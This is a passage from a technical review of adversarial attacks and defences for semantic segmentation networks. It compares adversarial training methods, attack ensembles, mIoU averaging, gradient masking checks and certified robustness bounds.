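| SegPGD, 3 steps | 75.4 | 14.5 | 71.0 | 13.0 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 75.0 | 17.0 | 69.9 | 22.8 |
| SegPGD, 7 steps | 74.5 | 19.2 | 70.2 | 23.1 |

The number of training steps seems to matter more than the choice of attack. On Cityscapes, SegPGD's advantage over PGD is nine points with three steps and 0.3 points with seven. Gu and colleagues also tested the VOC networks with 100 steps of SegPGD, which lowered the three-step network to 10.3% and the seven-step network to 17.0%. They called the results state of the art but said there was still much room for improvement.

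One of their results suggests that these scores were too high. They computed perturbations on a PSPNet and applied them to a DeepLabV3 that they had trained with three-step SegPGD. This black-box attack reduced mIoU on VOC to 16.9%, while 100 steps of white-box PGD on the DeepLabV3 itself reduced it only to 18.2%. The budget therefore allowed stronger perturbations than the white-box attack found.

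### Ten attacks on 22 networks

Halmosi and colleagues doubted the published results because the defended networks did almost as well on clean images as ordinary ones, whereas making an image classifier robust usually lowers its clean accuracy. They collected 22 adversarially trained networks, ran ten attacks on every image with perturbations of up to 8/255, and kept the most damaging result for each image and metric.

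In *Robust Segmentation Evaluation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) published ten attacks as a code package with fixed settings, so that users can test a new network without tuning anything. Two of the attacks are their own and combine the Adam optimiser with PGD's projection. Four come from the early version of SEA. The other four are minimum-norm attacks: ALMA prox, PDPGD, and DAG with two step sizes. They cut the perturbations from these four down to 8/255 where necessary.

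They used the published weights for DDC-AT but trained new SegPGD-AT networks with Gu and colleagues' code, because the originals are not public. They also trained networks with PGD and SegPGD, perturbing every image in every batch. The table gives the PSPNet results in per cent, before and after the attacks.

| Training | VOC, accuracy | VOC, mIoU | Cityscapes, accuracy | Cityscapes, mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
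| Ordinary | 91.9 → 0.0 | 68.9 → 0.0 | 93.1 → 0.0 | 66.3 → 0.0 |
| DDC-AT | 91.4 → 0.0 | 67.5 → 0.0 | 92.8 → 0.0 | 63.9 → 0.0 |
| PGD, half perturbed | 91.2 → 0.5 | 66.7 → 0.1 | 92.5 → 0.0 | 61.9 → 0.0 |
| SegPGD, half perturbed | 88.2 → 0.2 | 51.6 → 0.0 | 91.8 → 0.0 | 59.7 → 0.0 |
| PGD, all perturbed | 79.3 → 39.3 | 24.3 → 5.4 | 83.8 → 51.5 | 32.7 → 16.4 |
| SegPGD, all perturbed | 79.1 → 46.2 | 23.3 → 5.9 | 83.3 → 69.8 | 31.2 → 20.3 |

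Every network trained on batches in which half the images were clean had near-zero accuracy under attack, and the DeepLabV3 results are almost the same. The PGD rows give the clearest comparison, because Halmosi and colleagues changed only the share of perturbed images. On VOC, increasing that share raised accuracy under attack from 0.5% to 39.3% but cut clean mIoU from 66.7% to 24.3%.

The accuracies on VOC also look better than they are, because background makes up 74% of the pixels in the validation set. A network that labeled every pixel as background would score 74%, not far below the 79.3% that the fully perturbed PGD network scores on clean images. When Halmosi and colleagues counted only object pixels, that network's accuracy was 40.6% on clean images and 8.2% under attack, so most of the pixels it still labels correctly under attack are background.

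The retest is weaker evidence about the original SegPGD-AT networks than about DDC-AT. On clean VOC images, the retrained SegPGD-AT PSPNet scored 16 points lower in mIoU than the DDC-AT one, whereas Gu and colleagues found a difference of half a point, so the retrained network is apparently not a close copy of the original. Its settings also match those of the PGD networks, which were trained with three attack steps, so the seven-step version, the strongest in the original paper, probably remains untested. It would still be surprising if that version proved robust, since it was trained on the same half-clean batches.

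The teams also prepare their images differently. Xu et al. and Gu et al. cut each image into overlapping tiles, attack the tiles and average the network's outputs where they overlap, which improves the label map. For clean images only, they also average in the output for a mirrored copy. Halmosi et al. attack the whole image without tiling or mirroring, and the DDC-AT PSPNet then scores 67.5% on clean VOC images instead of 76.0%. Croce, Singh and Hein resize each VOC image to 512 × 512 pixels for PIR-AT and attack the central 473 × 473 crop.

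Scores from different papers can therefore differ by several points even without an attack. But SEA on cropped images and the ten attacks on whole images both reduced DDC-AT's score to zero, so image preparation does not explain its failure.

Halmosi and colleagues also ran the minimum-norm attacks without capping the perturbation size, to see how large a perturbation the attacks need. Ordinary networks start to lose robustness at about 0.25/255, and DDC-AT and SegPGD-AT networks at about 0.5/255. Training on half-clean batches roughly doubles the perturbation needed, but Halmosi and colleagues consider the gain practically insignificant because both values are smaller than one step of an 8-bit image. Some of the other networks keep a little robustness up to about 16/255.

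Some newer defences have so far been tested only against short attacks. Song and colleagues report PGD attacks of at most 20 steps on their adversarially trained DeepLabV3 from 2026. The DDC-AT PSPNet kept 19.0% mIoU under a 20-step attack but none under SEA. The newer network may be more robust, since its architecture and training are different, but a score under a 20-step attack is not enough to show that.

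### PIR-AT

The backbone of a segmentation network usually starts with weights from a classifier trained on ImageNet. Croce, Singh and Hein instead used weights from adversarially trained classifiers, a method they call PIR-AT (Pre-trained ImageNet Robust adversarial training). The rest of the network starts from random weights. During training, they perturbed every image using PGD on the cross-entropy loss at 4/255. They also tried their new attack losses for training, but these did no better than cross-entropy.

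The UPerNet with a ConvNeXt-T backbone from the earlier comparison of attacks was trained with five attack steps for 50 epochs on the VOC training images. It kept 71.7% accuracy and 34.6% mIoU under SEA at 8/255, twice the perturbation size used in training. On clean images it did almost as well as a normally trained network of the same design, with 92.7% accuracy against 93.4% and about 75% mIoU against 77.2%.

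Croce, Singh and Hein varied the starting weights, the number of attack steps and the length of training. These are the results for the same architecture on VOC under SEA, as accuracy / mIoU in per cent:

| Starting backbone | Epochs | Attack steps | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50 | 2 | 93.4 / 77.4 | 2.6 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Robust | 50 | 2 | 92.9 / 75.9 | 86.7 / 60.8 | 50.2 / 21.0 |
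| Ordinary | 300 | 2 | 93.1 / 76.3 | 86.5 / 59.6 | 44.1 / 16.6 |
| Ordinary | 50 | 5 | 91.9 / 73.1 | 86.7 / 59.0 | 65.3 / 28.2 |
| Robust | 50 | 5 | 92.7 / 75.2 | 88.6 / 64.9 | 71.7 / 34.6 |
| Ordinary | 300 | 5 | 92.8 / 75.5 | 88.6 / 64.8 | 71.5 / 35.1 |

The network in the first row has almost no robustness. A robust backbone, longer training or more attack steps each bring the accuracy at 4/255 to nearly 87%, so none of the three is essential at that perturbation size. At 8/255, the number of steps matters most. With five steps, 300 epochs from an ordinary backbone give nearly the same result as 50 epochs from a robust one, so on VOC the robust backbone mainly saves training time, by a factor of six here. This doesn't count the time needed to train the robust classifier, but several such classifiers are publicly available.

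The network in the first row was trained only on perturbed images and still had no robustness at 8/255, so clean images in the batch cannot fully explain why DDC-AT failed. A network trained only against very short attacks may learn to resist those and little else.

On ADE20K, the robust backbone improved robustness as well as saving time. With five steps and 128 epochs, it gave 55.5% accuracy and 17.2% mIoU at 4/255, compared with 52.2% and 12.8% from an ordinary backbone. But the PIR-AT network scored only 31.7% mIoU on clean images, compared with 41.1% for an ordinary network, and its mIoU fell to 4.9% at 8/255.

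The architecture accounts for part of the success on VOC. Croce, Singh and Hein also applied PIR-AT to a PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone, the design DDC-AT had used. This model kept 50.6% accuracy and 11.2% mIoU at 8/255, compared with DDC-AT's zero, but did much worse than the UPerNet. Its clean mIoU was 68.9%, seven points below DDC-AT's. The robust ResNet-50 is also a weaker starting point than the ConvNeXt-T, with 35.0% accuracy on ImageNet under attack at 4/255 compared with 49.5%.

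They also checked whether perturbations computed on other networks would do more damage than SEA, as had happened with SegPGD-AT. On ADE20K at 8/255, perturbations from a less robust network left a PIR-AT network with 63.1% accuracy, while SEA left it with 33.3%. An attack that makes good use of the network's own gradients is expected to do more damage than perturbations computed on another network.

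Halmosi and colleagues included two PIR-AT networks in their retest, under the name SEA-AT. For the smaller one, called tiny, their ten attacks left 71.8% accuracy and 32.8% mIoU, close to the originally reported 71.7% and 34.6%. Much of the accuracy again comes from the background, since labelling every pixel as background would score 74%. However, that would give an mIoU of only about 3.5%, and the tiny network still labelled 53.0% of object pixels correctly under attack, compared with 9.1% for the fully perturbed SegPGD version of PSPNet.

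### Class-wise and image-wise mIoU

The disagreement about PIR-AT comes from a second way of averaging the IoU. All the mIoU scores so far in this section are class-wise: for each class, one adds up the pixel counts over all images and computes a single IoU. Halmosi and colleagues also report an image-wise score, which computes the IoU separately in each image and averages afterwards. With $N$ images and $K$ classes, the two are

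$$\text{class-wise} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\frac{\sum_n TP_{k,n}}{\sum_n (TP_{k,n}+FP_{k,n}+FN_{k,n})}$$

$$\text{image-wise} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{n}\sum_{k}\frac{TP_{k,n}}{TP_{k,n}+FP_{k,n}+FN_{k,n}}$$

Suppose one image shows a bird of 9,000 pixels and another a bird of 100 pixels. The network labels the large bird perfectly and misses the small one. The class-wise IoU for birds is 9,000/9,100, or 98.9%. The per-image IoUs are 100% and 0%, so their average is 50%.

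Objects in real images vary in size at least this much. *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (Wang, Berman and colleagues, 2023) shows one Cityscapes car whose side mirror covers about 2,000 pixels and another car that covers only about 1,000 in total. The researchers recommend reporting image-level scores alongside the usual mIoU, especially where small objects matter for safety. They ranked 15 networks on clean images using both kinds of score and got nearly the same order.

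The tiny PIR-AT network scores 72.1% class-wise and 74.1% image-wise on clean images, but 32.8% and 13.2% under attack. From the gap between the two scores under attack, Halmosi and colleagues infer that the network is robust on large objects at the expense of small ones, which they call a size bias. In the two bird photographs they use as an illustration, the attacks completely erase the small birds but leave much of the large one.

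Another possible explanation depends on how the image-wise score treats classes that are not in the image. VOC has 21 classes, and most of its images show the background and one or two kinds of object. If a class appears in neither the human labels nor the network's output, its IoU is 0/0, and the formula does not specify how to score it.

Judging by the published scores, the calculation must leave out absent classes. If it counted them as 0%, an image with three of the 21 classes could score at most 3/21, or 14%, but clean images average 74.1%. If it counted them as 100%, almost any attacked image would score well above zero, but the ordinary networks fall to 0.00%.

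The remaining classes are those the network predicts somewhere although they are not in the image. The formula gives them an IoU of 0%, however few pixels are involved. For example, in an image with 9,000 pixels of background and 1,000 of cat, the network might get everything right except ten background pixels, labeling five "bus" and five "sofa".

| Classes in the average | Scores | Image's mIoU |
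|---|---|---|
| Background and cat | 99.9%, 100% | 99.9% |
| Background, cat, bus and sofa | 99.9%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 50.0% |

Ten stray pixels halve the score, although the network has not lost any object.

A simple bound suggests that stray classes did enter the average. The union in the denominator of a class's IoU cannot be larger than the image. Each class's IoU is therefore at least its number of correct pixels divided by the size of the image, and adding these up over the classes gives

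$$\sum_k \mathrm{IoU}_k \ge \text{pixel accuracy}$$

If an image's score counts only the $m$ classes that are really in the image, the score is at least the accuracy divided by $m$. None of the ten attacks pushes the tiny network's average accuracy below 71.8%. So if no image had more than five classes, the image-wise score would be at least 14.4%, even if the attacks erased every small object. With three classes in every image, it would be at least 23.9%. The reported score is only 13.2%, even though few VOC images contain close to five classes.

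One of the individual attacks is an even clearer case. It lowers the tiny network's accuracy only from 92.8% to 92.4% and its class-wise mIoU from 72.1% to 69.1%, but its image-wise score falls from 74.1% to 20.0%. If each image had at most four classes, the image-wise score could not fall below 23.1%. Scattered stray pixels would explain these numbers well, since they would hardly affect accuracy or the class-wise score.

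The same pattern shows up without any attack. When Halmosi and colleagues removed the background pixels, the ordinary tiny network had an accuracy of 88.2% on clean images but an image-wise score of only 43.1%. Without background, the two scores should be equal on images with a single kind of object, as many VOC images are. But the image-wise score is about half the accuracy, as though a typical image had one extra class with a score of zero.

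If stray classes do count, the image-wise score can also be higher for a network that ignores objects. On an image that is 74% background and has one kind of object, a network that labels every pixel background scores (74% + 0%)/2 = 37%, above the 13.2% of the tiny PIR-AT network. The fully perturbed SegPGD version of PSPNet scores 13.3% image-wise under attack, about the same as PIR-AT, although it labels only about a sixth as many object pixels correctly.

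There may still be a size bias. The bird photographs are direct evidence of one, though there are only two, and small objects would naturally be easier to erase. But the gap between 32.8% and 13.2% cannot measure it, because the lower figure probably reflects both erased objects and stray labels. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving out every class missing from the human labels, whether or not the network predicts it. Under their rule, the image with ten stray pixels keeps its 99.9% score, while an erased bird still scores zero. Rescoring the attacked label maps this way would show how many objects the PIR-AT networks lose.

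## How to tell whether an attack is near the true minimum

Nobody can compute the smallest perturbation exactly for networks of practical size, so researchers cannot compare an attack's result with the true minimum. They can only look for signs that the attack missed it, such as another attack or a longer run finding a smaller perturbation. Passing these checks does not prove that a result is the minimum. A guaranteed lower bound would show how far above the minimum the result could be, but existing guarantees mostly cover other networks and a different norm.

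### Comparing different kinds of attack

ALMA prox found the smallest perturbations on all seven ordinary networks in Rony and colleagues' benchmark, but it can be much too weak on a robust network. Halmosi and colleagues included it among their ten attacks on the tiny PIR-AT network, at a budget of 8/255. The network labeled 92.8% of pixels correctly on clean images, 90.6% under ALMA prox, and 71.8% under the ten attacks together. On object pixels alone, it labeled 81.7% correctly under ALMA prox and 53.0% under the ten together.

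Part of this gap comes from cutting the perturbations back to 8/255. ALMA prox looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify 99% of the pixels, with no limit on size. If it returns one of size 32/255, cutting it back weakens a perturbation that was optimized for a different goal. An attack designed for the 8/255 limit could ignore the most resistant pixels and concentrate on the rest, whereas ALMA prox keeps raising the weight of resistant pixels, apart from the hardest 1%.

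A minimum-norm attack is also at a slight disadvantage when its perturbation is below the limit, because it doesn't use the rest of the budget. On the ordinary version of the tiny network, ALMA prox left 0.93% of pixels correct and the ensemble left none. ALMA prox had already met its target of 99% of pixels misclassified, and it isn't designed to exceed that target.

Halmosi and colleagues also write that their minimum-norm attacks ignored background pixels, but the mask probably covered only the void pixels. Background makes up 74% of the pixels on VOC, so ignoring it would seriously weaken an attack. Such an attack would be unlikely to leave less than 1% of all pixels correct, as these did.

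In *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, Croce, Singh and Hein tested their own attacks on ALMA prox's task. They counted the images on which each attack failed to make 99% of the pixels wrong at each perturbation size, using 160 random VOC images and two versions of the same architecture. On the ordinarily trained version, ALMA prox, APGD with the masked loss and the full SEA ensemble performed similarly, with SEA slightly ahead at most sizes. ALMA prox fell far behind only on the PIR-AT version, where it failed on 77% of the images at 32/255 and APGD succeeded on all of them. However, APGD needs a new run for every perturbation size, while one run of ALMA prox gives the whole curve.

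ALMA prox's settings may explain some of its failures. Its largest step is about 0.26/255, so changing a colour value by 32/255 takes roughly 125 full steps in the same direction, and the steps shrink to a tenth of their initial size during the run. Such small steps suit ordinary networks, which fail at perturbations below 1/255. When Halmosi and colleagues compared the minimum-norm attacks without a cap, ALMA prox was clearly best where small perturbations sufficed, but the other attacks improved the combined result at larger sizes.

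The best attack also depends on how the network was trained. The table gives image-wise mIoU in per cent for DeepLabV3 on Cityscapes, with perturbations limited to 8/255. The two PAdam attacks come from Halmosi and colleagues.

| Attack | Ordinary | DDC-AT | PGD, all perturbed | SegPGD, all perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2 | 49.6 | 33.4 | 32.7 |
| DAG, step 0.003 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 33.5 | 32.8 |
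| ALMA prox | 1.9 | 1.4 | 30.9 | 30.5 |
| PAdam, cosine loss | 0.0 | 0.6 | 22.6 | 25.4 |
| PAdam, cross-entropy | 1.4 | 1.1 | 20.7 | 23.1 |
| APGD, Jensen–Shannon | 0.7 | 0.7 | 17.2 | 25.1 |
| All ten attacks | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.9 | 21.8 |

On the ordinary network, every attack in the table nearly succeeds, so testing on that network alone would not show which attacks are unreliable. On the last two networks, DAG has no effect and ALMA prox has very little, and a different attack is strongest on each. The ensemble does better than any single attack, but adding an eleventh attack might lower its scores of 15.9% and 21.8%.

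### More iterations, restarts and larger budgets

Running the same attack for more iterations is a check that takes less computation. Croce, Singh and Hein ran SEA on the PIR-AT network with 50, 100, 200, 300 and 500 iterations per loss. The scores fell substantially up to 300 iterations, then by only about 0.1 points between 300 and 500. The results also hardly depended on the random starting points. Over three repetitions at 12/255, the accuracy was 28.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

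An attack's results can be consistent across runs and still be wrong. In the same three repetitions, the Jensen–Shannon loss alone gave 38.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. That spread is almost as small as SEA's, but the result is more than ten points too high. Restarting from another random point can correct an unlucky start, but not a weakness that all the runs share, such as an unsuitable loss.

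An attack's score can level off before it is near the true minimum. Xu and colleagues saw little change in DDC-AT's score after six attack steps and took it to be nearly final, but later attacks reduced it to zero. The score can also level off as the budget grows. In Croce, Singh and Hein's tests, their version of CosPGD left this network with 7.1% accuracy at 2/255, 6.5% at 4/255 and 4.5% at 8/255. SEA left 0.2% at 2/255, so the small decline under CosPGD is not evidence that the remaining pixels are very hard to change.

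A simple test for a broken attack is to run it with a very large budget. With no limit on the perturbation, an attacker could replace the image with a completely different one, so an attack that still fails is broken. An attack can pass this test and still get stuck at smaller budgets, as Croce, Singh and Hein's early attacks did.

### When every attack relies on the same gradients

ALMA prox, DAG, PDPGD, PAdam and SEA all follow gradients of the network under attack. If those gradients are useless, a problem called gradient masking, these attacks can all fail together, so their agreement would not show that they are near the true minimum.

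A simple defence would round every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before passing the image to the network. A tiny change to the image then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attack that follows the gradient would stay at its starting point, however many iterations it ran. But the network could still be fragile. Changing a value from 119 to 121 changes the network's input from 112 to 128, so a change of 2 becomes a change of 16.

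Black-box attacks that use only the network's outputs can reveal such a failure. That is why AutoAttack, the standard ensemble for image classifiers, includes a black-box attack alongside three gradient-based ones. SEA has no black-box component, because designing an effective one for segmentation is an open problem. Croce, Singh and Hein argue that gradient masking is typically not an issue for adversarially trained networks. They are more sceptical of defences that clean the image with an autoencoder or a Wiener filter before segmenting it. Researchers have tested these defences only against attacks with limited budgets, and stronger attacks have broken similar defences for classifiers.

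Perturbations computed on another network are a partial substitute, since they do not use the defended network's gradients. In 2017, this check showed that CRF-RNN's apparent robustness came from weak gradients. If the perturbations fail, gradient masking is still possible, because a perturbation that works on one network may not suit another. In Croce, Singh and Hein's tests on ADE20K at 8/255, perturbations computed on an ordinary network lowered a PIR-AT network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.6%, while SEA reduced it to 33.3%.

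### Scoring a solver against the best known result

Researchers can also run many attacks on the same images and use the smallest successful perturbation found for each image as an estimate of the true minimum. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) did this for image classifiers. It tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine networks, allowing each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For attacks that take a fixed perturbation size, it searched for the smallest size that worked.

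Their optimality score compares areas under the curve of accuracy against perturbation size. Let $\rho$ be the clean accuracy, and let $\varepsilon_0$ be the size at which the combined best results reduce accuracy to zero. If $A$ is the area under a solver's curve up to $\varepsilon_0$, and $A^\star$ the area for the combined best results, the score is

$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^\star}$$

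A solver that matches the best known result on every image scores 1, and one that never succeeds within $\varepsilon_0$ scores 0.

For a segmentation version, take three images whose best known norms are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, in units of 1/255, and a solver that finds 0.3, 0.3 and 2. No image counts as a failure at the start, so $\rho = 1$, and $\varepsilon_0 = 0.5$. Each area equals the average norm, with any norm above 0.5 counted as 0.5. The solver's area is 0.367 and the best area is 0.333, so

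$$\xi = \frac{0.5 - 0.367}{0.5 - 0.333} = 0.8$$

The third image would count the same if the solver had found 200 instead of 2, so a few complete failures cannot dominate the score as they dominate a mean norm. But the score depends on which other solvers were tested. If a new attack found 0.1 on the first image, the old solver's score would drop from 0.8 to 0.67, although its own results stayed the same. A score of 1 therefore means that no tested attack did better, and all of them may still be far from the true minimum.

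No attack in *AttackBench* scored 100%. For the ℓ∞ norm, the best was a version of APGD that targets several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best outcome. It scored 97.6% on small images and 99.2% on ImageNet. On ImageNet, one library's implementation of APGD scored 97.0%, while the original code scored 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues observed that the library's default loss was the difference of logits ratio, while the original code used cross-entropy.

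These rankings do not hold for segmentation. PDPGD scored 98.2% on the ImageNet classifiers, but its median perturbation in Rony and colleagues' untargeted attacks on the Cityscapes DeepLabV3+ was 1.06/255, against 0.24/255 for ALMA prox. A segmentation benchmark of the same kind would also be slow to run, since a single 500-iteration attack on the Cityscapes validation set takes about 24 hours on the largest network they tested.

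### Guaranteed lower bounds

Certification methods approach the minimum from below, by proving that no perturbation under some size can change certain labels. Exact verification does not yet scale to the networks in this report. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) reports that even the leading verification competitions include only segmentation networks with fewer than a million parameters. The tiny PIR-AT network has about 60 million.

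Randomised smoothing scales better because it treats the network as a black box. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value, runs the network, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, adapted it to segmentation with a method called SegCertify. Their smoothed network assigns a label to a pixel only if that label has a probability above a threshold $\tau$ under the noise. Otherwise it abstains. The certified radius is

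$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\tau = 0.75$, the radius is $0.25 \times 0.674 = 0.17$.

The formula follows from how a perturbation shifts the cloud of noisy images. A shift of ℓ2 length $r$ can lower a label's probability from $\tau$ to no less than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\tau) - r/\sigma)$. This equals one half when $r = R$, so below that radius the label is still more likely than all the others combined. (Its probability may fall below $\tau$, however, in which case the smoothed network could abstain on the perturbed image.)

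Without abstention, the common radius would be the smallest radius of any pixel, so one unstable pixel could ruin the certificate for the whole image. Abstentions are most common where different classes meet, so the guarantee is often missing along object outlines.

The probabilities are unknown, so SegCertify estimates them. It picks a likely label for each pixel from ten noisy copies of the image, then uses $n$ new copies to test whether the label's probability exceeds $\tau$. A Cityscapes image requires 2,097,152 such tests. If each test had a 0.1% chance of wrongly certifying a pixel, there could be about 2,000 errors.

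To keep the chance of any error in the image below 0.1%, the first pixel to pass must meet a much stricter level of $0.001/2{,}097{,}152$, or about $4.8 \times 10^{-10}$. If all $n$ copies agree, the test's p-value is $\tau^n$, so the method cannot certify anything unless

$$\tau^n \le 4.8 \times 10^{-10}$$

This takes at least 75 copies for $\tau = 0.75$ and 419 for $\tau = 0.95$. Fischer and colleagues used 100 and 500. With 300 copies, the formula allows thresholds up to about 0.93, and they did see certified accuracy collapse just above 0.92.

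The table gives their results for an HRNet on 100 Cityscapes images. In the quarter-size rows, the network processes a copy of each image at a quarter of its width and height, and the method certifies the enlarged label map.

| Network input | $\sigma$ | $\tau$ | ℓ2 radius | Accuracy | mIoU | Abstained | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter size | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 84% | 43% | 7% | 70 |
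| Quarter size | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 83% | 42% | 11% | 229 |
| Quarter size | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 77% | 38% | 20% | 230 |
| Full size | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 88% | 59% | 11% | 93 |
| Full size | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 34% | 6% | 40% | 92 |

An ordinary full-size HRNet reaches 97% accuracy and 81% mIoU, so the guarantee considerably reduces performance. Shrinking the image removes some of the noise, which helps the quarter-size network tolerate $\sigma = 0.50$.

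These radii do not directly bracket the attack results in earlier sections, because they limit the ℓ2 norm. A single colour value could use up the whole radius of 0.82 by changing by 209/255. If all 6.3 million values change equally, each can change by only

$$\frac{0.82}{\sqrt{6{,}291{,}456}} \approx 0.00033$$

or 0.08/255. Smoothing therefore guarantees the certified labels against any perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm up to 0.08/255. This may seem close to ALMA prox's median of 0.24/255 on DeepLabV3+, but the two numbers describe different networks. The guarantee applies to the smoothed HRNet, and ALMA prox attacked an ordinary network without added noise. To bracket a minimum, one would have to attack and certify the same network under the same norm.

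Later work has mostly tried to certify more pixels or to do it faster. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) reduces abstentions while keeping the ℓ2 guarantee. LocalizedLP uses the fact that nearby pixels influence a label most, but Massena and colleagues report that it used 153,600 noisy samples and 1,204 seconds per Cityscapes image.

A low abstention rate can be misleading, because a network that always gives the same wrong label is perfectly stable. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) compares ordinary Gaussian smoothing with a version that adds noise along meaningful variations of a face image. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the certified mIoU was 5.4% for ordinary smoothing and 57.4% for the new version. When the noise increased to $\sigma = 1.0$, ordinary smoothing abstained less often, but its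 mIoU was near zero because its predictions had collapsed.

*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) samples perturbed images from an allowed set and guarantees, with a chosen confidence, that the predicted labels stay the same for a large share of such samples. This is weaker than a guarantee against every perturbation. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the entries of their adversarial perturbations, the perturbations did almost no damage, so a network can withstand nearly all random perturbations and still fail under an adversarial one.

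Massena and colleagues come closest to a lower bound for ALMA prox's problem. They build networks with a known Lipschitz constant $L$, which means that an input change of ℓ2 norm $r$ can change the logits by at most $Lr$. If the top two logits at a correctly labelled pixel differ by $M$, the cheapest way to make them equal is to move each by $M/2$, a change of length $M/\sqrt{2}$. Changing that label therefore takes an input perturbation of at least

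$$R_i = \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

Errors at different pixels require changes to different logits, so their squared costs add up. Making $n$ pixels wrong takes an ℓ2 norm of at least

$$\sqrt{R_1^2 + R_2^2 + \dots + R_n^2}$$

where the sum covers the $n$ pixels with the smallest radii, and pixels that are already wrong have radius zero. For example, if 10,000 pixels each have a radius of 0.01, changing one takes at least 0.01, but changing all of them takes at least 1.

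This calculation takes less than 0.1 seconds for a 1024 × 1024 image, about 600 times faster than smoothing, and involves no sampling error. The bound can be loose because it allows any logit change of length $Lr$, including those that no input perturbation can produce. It also applies only to networks built this way, so it cannot be used to check the published results for DeepLabV3+ or PIR-AT. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of such networks, describes their use in segmentation as recent and mentions an application to medical images.

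### Perturbations smaller than one 8-bit step

Even an accurate minimum can be too small for an attacker to use, because saving the attacked image as an 8-bit file rounds away any perturbation below half a step (0.5/255), such as one of 0.24/255.

If the largest change in a perturbation is between half a step and a full step (1/255), rounding alters the perturbation without removing it. A change of 0.6 steps becomes a full step, and a change of 0.4 steps disappears. ALMA prox's median norm of 0.81/255 on the DDC-AT network for Cityscapes is in this range. The rounded perturbation has a norm of 1/255 and a different pattern, so one would have to run the network again to see how many labels are still wrong. Because a minimum-norm attack stops just past the 99% threshold, even a slight disturbance may bring it back below.

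An attacker who has to send a file can search over whole steps instead. The smallest possible norm is then 1/255, where each colour value stays the same or moves up or down by one. Arnab and colleagues' FGSM attack at 1/255 makes such changes, and it cut PSPNet's mIoU on Cityscapes by about a third. A stronger search would probably do more damage, but a fractional perturbation of 0.24/255 does not prove that a whole-step perturbation of 1/255 can make the network misclassify 99% of the pixels.

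Someone who can alter the numbers in memory after the software has decoded the image can make fractional changes, but might also be able to overwrite the label map directly. An attacker who changes the scene in front of a camera has much less control, because lighting, viewing angle and sensor noise all affect the pixel values. Rony and colleagues computed their VOC perturbations on already resized images, so an attacker who supplies the original file would need a perturbation that survives the resizing.

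A minimum below 1/255 is still relevant to an attacker with a larger budget, such as 8/255, which is more than eight times the perturbation needed. Rounding the image to store it as a file moves each colour value by at most a sixteenth of that budget, so it is much less of an obstacle than for a perturbation below 1/255.
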